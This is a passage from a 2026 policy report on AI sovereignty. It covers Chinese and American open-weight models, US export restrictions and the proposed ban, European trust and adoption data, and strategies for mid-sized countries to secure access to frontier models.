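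After the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 16 October, Beijing proposed its own rules, which would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The rules would also cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. They would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would not restrict access through websites and APIs.

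Existing copies of K3 are therefore safe, but access to its successor may not be, since a model isn't public until its developer releases it. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that Beijing wants releases to continue but also wants a say in them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for openness. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Beijing has not yet published a final list, so nobody can tell how often it would refuse permission.

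American companies also publish weights, though rarely those of their best models. Meta has kept Muse Spark closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models called GPT-OSS. The larger was only slightly behind the best Chinese open model at the end of that year, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish its Nemotron models, because free models give customers more uses for its chips. It has also invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI.

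Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives its size as 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 250 gigabytes and fit on two H200 chips, which makes Beam much more practical for a hospital than K3. Europe's main contributions are Mistral's open-weight Large 3 and publicly funded models such as Apertus. A buyer who distrusts both Washington and Beijing can use these European models, but would have to accept weaker performance.

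The Chinese models may also depend on the American ones more than they seem to. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. The House report attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for attempting it on a large scale, and that new defences had reduced the reasoning a copier could extract by 90 to 99%. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic and the committees believe, these defences will widen the gap between open and closed models, and foreign users who had hoped to avoid American providers will have to use models that are further behind. If the gap stays small through 2027, Anthropic and the committees probably overstated the importance of distillation.

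### The argument in Washington

K3 also revived an idea that parts of the Trump administration had tried before, a de facto ban on foreign open-weight models. Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that some officials wanted such a ban, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026).

American companies that use those models objected first. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the commerce secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It argued for rules based on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. The group warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*.

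Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many others published a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that nobody can take weights back after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They asked the US government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

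OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against Chinese open-weight models to officials that same week. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never called for a ban and thought one would be useless, because it would restrain law-abiding American businesses but not terrorists or hostile armies. He instead supported keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone turn a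 virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That is unfair to the testing proposal, which would also apply to Anthropic's own models, but Masnick has a point about the combined effect. With fewer chips and no distillation, Chinese developers would have weaker models to give away, and a country that relies on those models would fall further behind even without a ban.

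The companies' positions also match their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Anthropic loses sales to free competitors. Those interests are a reason to check their arguments, but they don't refute them. Much of the disagreement is about the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights. The Lisbon hospital can keep using a model it has downloaded even if Washington objects, but so could a criminal who had downloaded the same file.

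CTB with Zhou Zhou report that by mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese models from the commercial market. The restrictions so far concern the government's own purchases. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the administration barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products and services that month, which China's commerce ministry called an abuse of national security. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect private software and cloud companies to become more cautious too. A bill introduced on 1 October would go further and forbid federal agencies from buying any software that relies on a restricted Chinese model.

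None of this applies to a hospital in Lisbon, but American pressure could still affect it. The House report, published on 20 November, recommends building an American alternative and working with allies on durable rules. It also compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which the US government spent years urging allies to remove. Portugal effectively excluded that equipment from its 5G networks in 2023. The comparison is weaker for a downloaded model because, unlike network equipment, it needs no maintenance from its maker, but politicians may not care much about the difference.

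Suppliers could be affected sooner. The Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and any model substantially derived from theirs. Singapore's Qwen-based version of SEA-LION would probably count as a derived model. If the bill passes, a Portuguese company that fine-tunes Qwen for hospitals could not sell the same product to the US military, and might decide that a second version isn't worth maintaining.

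## Whether distrust changes what people use

Most Europeans say they distrust American technology companies, but there is little evidence that this has changed which AI models they use. Chinese open-weight models have gained many users since 2025, but American companies have adopted them too, and price and quality explain most of the growth better than distrust does. Distrust shows up more clearly in company budgets and in the decisions of a few public bodies.

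### What Europeans tell pollsters

In March 2026, Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) asked 6,698 people in six EU countries, in an online survey, how much they trusted various organisations "to handle your personal data responsibly". In the most quoted result, 84% chose "distrust somewhat" or "distrust a lot" for American technology companies. The news outlet Politico and the consultancy beBartlet commissioned the survey, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). The table gives the share who distrusted each kind of organisation.

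| Country | American companies | Chinese companies | European companies | Own government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 91% | 98% | 45% | 48% |
| France | 87% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Belgium | 87% | 93% | 41% | 44% |
| Spain | 86% | 94% | 57% | 64% |
| Italy | 85% | 92% | 49% | 62% |
| Poland | 62% | 80% | 42% | 51% |
| All six | 84% | 93% | 49% | 55% |

Almost half of the respondents also distrust European companies, so much of the 84% is probably distrust of technology companies in general. The gap in distrust between American and European companies is a better measure of how much nationality matters. It is 35 points overall, 46 in Germany and Belgium, and 20 in Poland. Poles are also much more likely to call the United States an ally or partner, with 58% doing so, compared with 28% to 34% in the other five countries.

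The question was only about worry over data, and it covered every kind of technology company, including social networks. The published results include no "don't know" answers, so people without an opinion may have had to take a side. Cluster17 interviewed people three months before the June 2026 order, so the poll doesn't show how Europeans reacted to being cut off.

Distrust matters much less when people describe how they choose a provider. In April 2026, YouGov surveyed about 5,400 people in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland, asking which one or two things mattered most to them in choosing services such as email or cloud storage (*European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026). Between 40% and 45% in each country named price, and a similar share named quality. Only 4% (in Spain) to 14% (in Germany) named having a headquarters in the EU or an allied country. Majorities in all five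 countries thought Europeans should be free to choose providers from anywhere, assuming they all follow EU rules.

The poll's file name suggests that BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, paid for it. The wording helps American companies, because many people distrust those companies out of doubt that EU rules will protect them. Data security was also on the list, and 27% to 54% chose it. Some who chose it may avoid American providers for that reason, so 4% to 14% is probably too low an estimate of how many people care where a provider is based.

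A survey for the Munich Security Conference that included Britain and Sweden also found severe distrust of American technology companies, and even greater distrust of the US government. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that Europeans want to become more independent of the United States but are not turning to China instead.

There is much less evidence from other continents, and Brazilians or Indonesians may not feel as Germans do. DigiconAsia describes a survey of company decision-makers in 30 markets, but the sponsor that commissioned it framed it around the risks that private and sovereign AI would address.

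### What companies plan to spend

Company executives are closer to actual purchases. Boston Consulting Group and Statista interviewed 555 executives and senior managers by telephone in 12 European countries in April and May 2026. *Europe's Race to Tech Readiness* (Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% described their company's investment in AI and technology sovereignty as a precaution, for example against geopolitical or regulatory risks. Only 13% saw it as a direct driver of business performance.

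In Germany, 43% of companies were already investing to reduce their dependence on non-European technology providers, and another 36% planned to. Among the German executives, 42% named North America as their most important partner region for AI and technology, but only 34% expected it to be in future. In France, 40% still expected to rely mainly on American partners. Across the survey, only 6% named China, now or in future.

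These answers are better evidence than the public polls, because a company that is already investing has made a decision. But the German sample was only 130 people, which gives each figure a margin of error of about eight points, and BCG sells advice on this kind of project. Some of the spending may also have little to do with the US government. One executive had an ordinary commercial reason for replacing critical software licences, which was to avoid price changes decided overseas.

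Companies that want to leave also find it hard. In BARC's *Data Sovereignty 2026* (2026), which software vendors sponsored, 44% of the 320 companies surveyed said a lack of staff held back their sovereignty projects. The share that reported technical hurdles rose from 26% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, perhaps because more companies had started such projects.

### Two billion downloads

Nobody publishes a count of who uses which model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. A year earlier, American models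 had been ahead, with 177 million downloads to China's 97 million.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are new models made by adapting existing ones. The Chinese share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The European share, almost all of it based on Mistral's models, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. Derivatives are a slightly better sign of real interest than downloads, because making one takes some work.

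A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. Software companies often have systems that automatically fetch a small model every time a programmer changes the code, and each fetch counts. If the Lisbon hospital downloaded a model once and 2,000 doctors used it for a year, that would be one download. About three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a model of that size did much worse than the commercial chatbot in the Portuguese government-website experiment. Most downloads therefore did not replace a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude.

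The totals also don't show where the users are, because Lambert and Brand classified models by the developer's headquarters. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41% on a broader count, and notes that people typically use models most in the region that produced them. Some of Qwen's growth must come from China itself, where distrust of American providers is irrelevant because Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell there.

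### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an American service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, publishes how many tokens each model processes. These counts measure use directly and include closed models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that developers sent 210 trillion tokens through the service in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens. The three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, so the often-quoted comparison of the Chinese and American totals leaves out more than a third of the traffic.

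Other figures from the same service seem to conflict because they are shares of different totals. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, but they counted only the ten most used open models each month. A study by OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz also counted closed models, and found that Chinese open models' share was 1.2% in late 2024 and peaked at nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

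OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably unusually sensitive to price. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT's own app, as most European chatbot users do, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through Microsoft. Free offers also inflate the figures. Sinolytics' *Radar 242* attributes a jump of about 150% in one week's volume to free access to models from China's Tencent and America's Nvidia.

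Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. According to Sinolytics, a million output tokens cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A company that used 90 million output tokens from DeepSeek and 10 million from Claude would pay about $25 for the first and $250 for the second, so 91% of its spending would still go to the American provider. OpenRouter's spending data show a milder version of this pattern. In programming, the largest category, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending in November and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%.

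### What scientists choose

Scientific papers show model choices that download counts and OpenRouter data miss. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model for research. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one, while a comparison may include models they would never use otherwise.

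The share of those papers that used OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models also reached 44%, and half of that was Qwen. Llama had 8.6% and Mistral 0.8%.

Chinese open-weight models were most popular with researchers in China. After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used one in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Of the papers with no visible link, 18.5% used other open-weight models and about 72% used closed models, which are mostly American.

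The true share of Chinese models outside China may be higher, because Dunivin could find the authors' institutions for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 77% of all single-family papers. Publication also takes months, so the figures reflect choices that scientists made well before June 2026. Dunivin acknowledges that the study cannot identify motives. Still, 9.2% is far below the 70% or more in the other counts, which suggests that scientists outside China have adopted Chinese models much less than downloads imply.

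### Why American companies switched as well

American companies have also adopted Chinese models on a large scale, which they should have had little reason to do if distrust of Washington were driving people to those models. Chinese models made up 4.5% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% every week from 8 February 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Human Progress. A Bloomberg estimate in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* put the share at about 60% by the summer. DoorDash and Airbnb are among the adopters.

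The companies mostly talk about money. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said this saved millions. Fortune (2026) puts the price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's and reports comparable benchmark results. Several American developers also replaced flat-rate subscriptions with charges per token, which made the cost more visible. DigitalToday reports that Amazon, Walmart and others then capped how much AI their employees could use or steered them to cheaper models.

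Companies that need the best model tend to stay with American providers. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Jon Gordner, who runs the software start-up Comment.io, said that saving a few dollars was not worth weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes.

Quality explains much of how users choose among open models. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Downloads of Chinese models overtook downloads of American ones about seven months later, a plausible delay if users were choosing by quality.

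Good American open models attract many downloads. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model had about 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its benchmark. If users were avoiding American models because of their origin, OpenAI's should not have done so well.

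Licences and ease of adaptation also favoured Qwen. Alibaba released 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone, in sizes that run on anything from a laptop to a large server, and most carry a licence that allows almost any use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models (those that also process images) from people and companies based in the EU. A Portuguese developer could have switched from Llama to Qwen for that reason alone, without being concerned about surveillance.

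The European developer Mistral lost nearly all its share of derivatives in two years, which is the hardest fact to explain if distrust is the main reason people turn to alternatives. Europeans distrust Chinese companies even more than American ones, so a user who distrusts American providers should prefer Mistral to Qwen. People may have wanted a European model but found none good enough, in which case their distrust was real but mattered less to them than quality.

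Distrust could still have influenced the choice between closed and open models. A company can run Qwen on its own machines without trusting Alibaba with its data, which would explain why German developers download Chinese models even though German executives avoid Chinese partners. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that developers download these models because they are free.

The evidence that Chinese open models gained users is strong because several independent counts agree. The evidence that price was the main reason on OpenRouter is fairly good, though it is mostly price comparisons and companies' own explanations. To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers would need to compare American customers with foreign ones of similar size and see whether the foreign customers switched more, but no published figures seem to allow this.

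### Before and after June 2026

The June 2026 order gave foreigners a sudden reason for distrust, so a rapid reaction should show up in the data. Officials certainly reacted in words. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making cut-offs normal, and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) said it had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

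OpenRouter's total volume rose only from 44.6 trillion tokens to 47.1 trillion in the week to 15 June, an increase of under 6%, compared with over 8% in the week to 22 November. Chinese models had already passed American ones there in February, and have led every week since about the beginning of May, six weeks before the order. Their lead was growing before the order and kept growing afterwards. In mid-September they led by 61 trillion tokens to 22 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

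Anthropic's revenue is also weak evidence of whether distrust changes what people use. Begeek's *Une crise politique qui ne freine pas la croissance d’Anthropic* (2026) reported on 18 June that the company's sales to businesses were still rising and had passed OpenAI's, but six days is far too little time for customers to cancel annual contracts. *Growing price pressure in the AI market* summarises a *Financial Times* report which found that Fable 5 lagged behind cheaper models such as DeepSeek's between June and August. The report attributed this to routing, in which companies send simple tasks to cheap models and save the expensive one for hard problems. Fable 5 was also offline for 18 days of that period, which would have reduced its use even if every customer had remained loyal.

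The order is a weak test of whether distrust changes what people use, because few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in its first three days. American companies lost it too, which also gave them a new reason to keep a substitute ready, so comparing them with foreign customers would understate the order's effect. The lack of a sudden shift is evidence against claims of a mass exodus, but customers could still switch gradually as contracts come up for renewal.

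### Public bodies that moved

Governments have more reason than start-ups to pay for independence, and France reacted fastest. 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026) reported on 17 June that the French government would introduce a Mistral-based tool for civil servants sooner than planned. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the restrictions on Anthropic proved that France needed its own tools. This is the best example of the order changing a government's plans, though France had backed Mistral for years and the announcement included no cost or results.

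The same report says that France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. The June order probably didn't cause that decision, because an intelligence agency can't select and vet a supplier in five days. An older wish for independence from American suppliers may have caused it. But Palantir sells software for searching and connecting records, so the DGSI could replace it without a French model as good as Fable 5.

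The only large switch with published costs is in office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft Office with the open-source package LibreOffice on about 30,000 government computers, partly for digital sovereignty. In December 2025 the state said nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against €9 million in one-off costs that year. Those are the government's own figures, and they leave out the time staff spent learning new programs. Court employees also complained of disruption when the state changed its email system.

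Schleswig-Holstein could act on its distrust and save money because a free word processor does nearly everything an official needs. The French civil servants' tool has to compete with ChatGPT, which is harder to match. Officials who find the tool worse can use ChatGPT on their own phones, so the number of licences the government buys will be a poor measure of whether they have switched.

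## Whether guaranteed access could replace independence

A government that can't match ChatGPT could bargain for secure access to American models instead. The American research institute RAND gave the EU this advice when the Commission was consulting on CADA. RAND suggested that the EU build infrastructure that AI developers can't do without, and use it to negotiate continued access to computing power and frontier models.

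The case for bargaining has three premises. The first is that frontier models matter a great deal, both to the economy and for defence against hackers. The second is that dependent states can't build their own. The third is that those states have something the United States needs, such as chipmaking machines, electricity, industrial data or customers. If the first premise is false, cheaper models will do, and if the third is false, dependent states have nothing to bargain with.

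### Europe 2031 and the Alliance Engine

The best-known argument for bargaining is a work of fiction, *Europe 2031*, which a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published on 11 June 2026, the day before Washington barred foreigners from Fable 5. In the story, hackers use a powerful open-weight model to launch a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027, and organisations that had switched to weaker European providers suffer most. In 2029 Washington starts rationing frontier AI by country, and EU governments lack the votes to retaliate. By 2031 the US is demanding control of ASML, the one European company that everybody needs.

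The authors want Europe to host tens of gigawatts of data centres, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, because "leverage comes from being indispensable." They also want a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and South Korea. The plan involves compromises, and Juijn, one of the authors, told Science Business that ideally Europeans would own all the data centres (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*).

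Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the story had projected a restriction like the June order for 2029. That supports the story's argument that access depends on politics, though the real restriction lasted 18 days and the fictional one never ends. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, objects in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that the scenario dramatises the danger of ignoring a real threat but leaves out the danger of preparing for one that never comes. Preparing needlessly would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so even ten gigawatts would cost close to $400 billion, and the chips lose value quickly.

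Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, makes the economic case in his essay "Alliance Engine". The economist Cristina Caffarra summarises it in a hostile reply, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). American labs would supply the models, and Europe would supply factories, process data and engineers who understand both. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Once the two sides had combined their assets, neither could easily exploit the other.

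In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht said the best outcome would be a supply chain across the whole alliance, in which each country does what it is good at. The interview's summary, however, presents him as wanting mid-sized countries to train frontier models together.

### What happens to the factory

Caffarra thinks the joint ventures would make Europe more dependent. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, and that a factory soon has no alternatives once it has connected an American model to its designs, contracts, prices and correspondence. She argues that a contract won't protect the factory for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. She points out that American search engines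 and app stores also needed European websites and apps, and Europeans still got poor terms.

Suppose a German toolmaker would gain €10 million a year from a frontier model and €7 million from a free open-weight one. It would pay at most €3 million a year for the frontier model. After two years of integration, switching to the open-weight model would cost €4 million. The provider could then raise the next year's price to nearly €7 million, and the toolmaker would still be better off staying that year.

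Caffarra is right that integration makes a provider harder to leave, but the toolmaker has some control over how much harder. It can keep its data in a form other models can read and regularly test a substitute. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, so switching can be easy, though it is harder to switch models on a production line than in a digital assistant.

The €3 million is what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The paper sorts possible futures by the size of this gap and the speed of progress. Leverage helps in almost all of them, and it helps most where doing without the best models would be hardest. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has the means and a motive to restrict access. The toolmaker's provider could also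 charge far more in that future, so the high prices Caffarra fears and the exclusion *Europe 2031* warns of would occur together.

High prices and exclusion still have different remedies. An American lab that earned a lot from German factories would lobby hard against a ban, so the capture that Caffarra describes might make access more secure as well as more expensive. But the prospect of lost revenue did not prevent the June order, and a company's lobbying is a weak guarantee for a government.

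### Who needs the best model

Jo Caudron, a Belgian technology writer, rejects the first premise. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where small electric cars and good public transport would be more useful. The evidence, including the University of Lisbon's chatbot test, supports his view for paperwork.

In hacking, however, the best closed models have a clear lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps, K3 got to step 17 on average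 and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking from those models.

A national cyber agency that uses K3 to search its own systems would therefore probably miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker could exploit. But Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that AI-run attacks so far have exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. The Lisbon hospital can fix these weaknesses without a frontier model. There are still only forecasts about whether whole economies will fall behind without the newest models.

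The second premise is mostly sound, since no dependent state can afford to train a frontier model alone. This matters less as long as Chinese companies keep publishing open-weight models.

The third premise is true of a few countries. After the June order, Judith Dada proposed in the *Economist* that these countries pool their strengths, as the blogger guywj recounts in *The Future’s Not Set*. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea memory chips, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. Portugal isn't on the list and would depend on its neighbours to bargain on its behalf.

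These strengths would be difficult to use as a threat. Some are already partly under American control, since US export rules cover certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings points out in *Middle power AI agency*. A cutoff would also take effect slowly. If the Dutch stopped ASML's exports, the machines already in Taiwan would keep making chips for some time, whereas Washington cut off Fable 5 in an evening. Meanwhile, ASML would lose its biggest customers. Any member of a coalition could also accept a separate deal, and Leicht concedes in *The Moonshot* that losing one member would make an already unstable group less stable.

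### What is on offer

Washington has already proposed a bargain of this kind. In December 2025 the State Department announced Pax Silica. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes it as an offer of American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to allies' chip factories, minerals and advanced production. The EU joined in late June 2026, according to Brookings.

In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*). The same month, the department warned 35 partner countries in a leaked letter that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). This somewhat supports Caffarra, because what membership required became clearer only after countries had joined.

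The Commerce Department also helps American companies sell AI abroad in packages that can combine chips, cloud services and models. By July it had received 78 applications, three times what it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the department chose 33 groups of companies, which will get priority in export licence reviews. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) The groups could apply for help with particular foreign deals from 30 November, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press.

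A faster licence would help a Portuguese buyer get its chips sooner, but it wouldn't guarantee that a model keeps running. Even the help for sellers is conditional, according to EconoTimes in *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in June, in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), that the programme might just approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

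The labs make their own agreements with governments. OpenAI's country programme, for example, includes data centres in the UAE and Norway. Chatham House advises mid-sized countries to offer AI companies specialised skills in return for guaranteed long-term access. A lab can promise not to withdraw a model for its own reasons, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers shows why that promise is useful. But the lab would still have to cut off access if the Commerce Department ordered it to.

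Trusted-partner access comes closest to what cyber agencies want, but it also failed fastest. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen countries, and that the June order cut them all off less than two weeks later. According to Chatham House, governments tried to renegotiate a trusted-partner scheme at the G7 summit in France that month. Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis took part alongside heads of state (*AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy*, 2026). The talks do not appear to have produced a published agreement, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait for the Commerce Department to lift its order.

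The UAE has gone furthest in accepting Washington's terms. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China in return for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, but it did not get an exemption from the June order.

### What would make a promise credible

A treaty, the obvious way to bind a future president, would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia notice that the US was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the US left six months later, as the treaty allowed. Six months' notice would give the Lisbon hospital plenty of time to change models.

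Without a treaty, the US government could still promise never to withdraw the previous model without warning, though it would be unlikely to agree to keep a dangerous model online for six months. The promise would be a small concession, since Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running throughout the June ban, and it would be enough for most hospitals and ministries. It would not help an agency that needs Mythos 5 because older models miss too much.

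Published criteria would let customers judge their risk before they buy. Woodward and Rogoyski would add advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for customers who lose access. The AI Diffusion Rule included some of these measures, such as preferential treatment for 18 close allies, but the next administration dropped the rule. Customers therefore can't count on criteria in a regulation to outlast the administration that wrote them, unless Congress puts them into law.

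Storing a closed model's weights in an allied country would change what Washington could do, whatever it had promised. If a Norwegian operator had a complete copy and the keys to decrypt it, an American order could stop the updates but not the model. If the developer kept control of the keys, it could make the copy useless by withholding them. Britain has a comparable arrangement for its American-made nuclear missiles. The British government says it can fire them without American permission, though it depends on the US to maintain them. A developer would be reluctant to agree, because the weights are its most valuable property and a second site would give thieves another place to steal them from. The US government would also have to license the export.

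Leicht and *Europe 2031* both count on mutual dependence to deter a cut-off. A threat works only if the damage it would do, multiplied by the chance that it is carried out, exceeds what Washington gains from a cut-off. Stopping ASML's exports would do enormous damage, but few people in Washington would expect the Dutch to try it over a three-week suspension of a chatbot. Smaller threats are easier to believe. For example, a government could sign contracts under which its payments stop, and it may move to a competitor without penalty, whenever an American order interrupts the service.

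### A layered strategy and its price

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend both bargaining and independence, in several layers of protection that each address a different risk. The costs below are their rough estimates, but they give none for diplomacy or basic security.

| Layer | What it protects against | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated access guarantees | Sudden loss of frontier models | No estimate |
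| Domestic computing to run stored open-weight or licensed models | Loss of any foreign service | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National control of data, with a legal right to audit AI systems | Foreign access to sensitive data | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Neglect of local languages | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Inability to judge or use what is available | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
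| Basic cybersecurity | Most of the AI-run attacks seen so far | No estimate |

A small country that spent $100 million on computing, $10 million on two adapted models and $30 million on testers and staff would pay $140 million in the first year. That is well under 1% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Several countries could share the cost, as they already do with European supercomputers. If money is short, Woodward and Rogoyski would fund basic security before training models, because a pound spent on patching "almost certainly buys more protection today".

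These layers also strengthen a government's bargaining position. The toolmaker could switch to a substitute, which limited what its provider could charge, and a government with a tested fallback can likewise refuse bad terms. But Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback "a floor, not parity". Britain has bought more of these layers than most countries. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing and has a respected institute for testing models, yet its users still lost access to Fable 5 in June, as did users everywhere else.

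Nothing on the list replaces guaranteed access for a cyber agency. Woodward and Rogoyski ask producer states to maintain access for allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they restrict it for everyone else. The Commerce Department's exemptions of 26 June went only to American organisations.

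## Who can test, monitor and withdraw a model once supply is spread out

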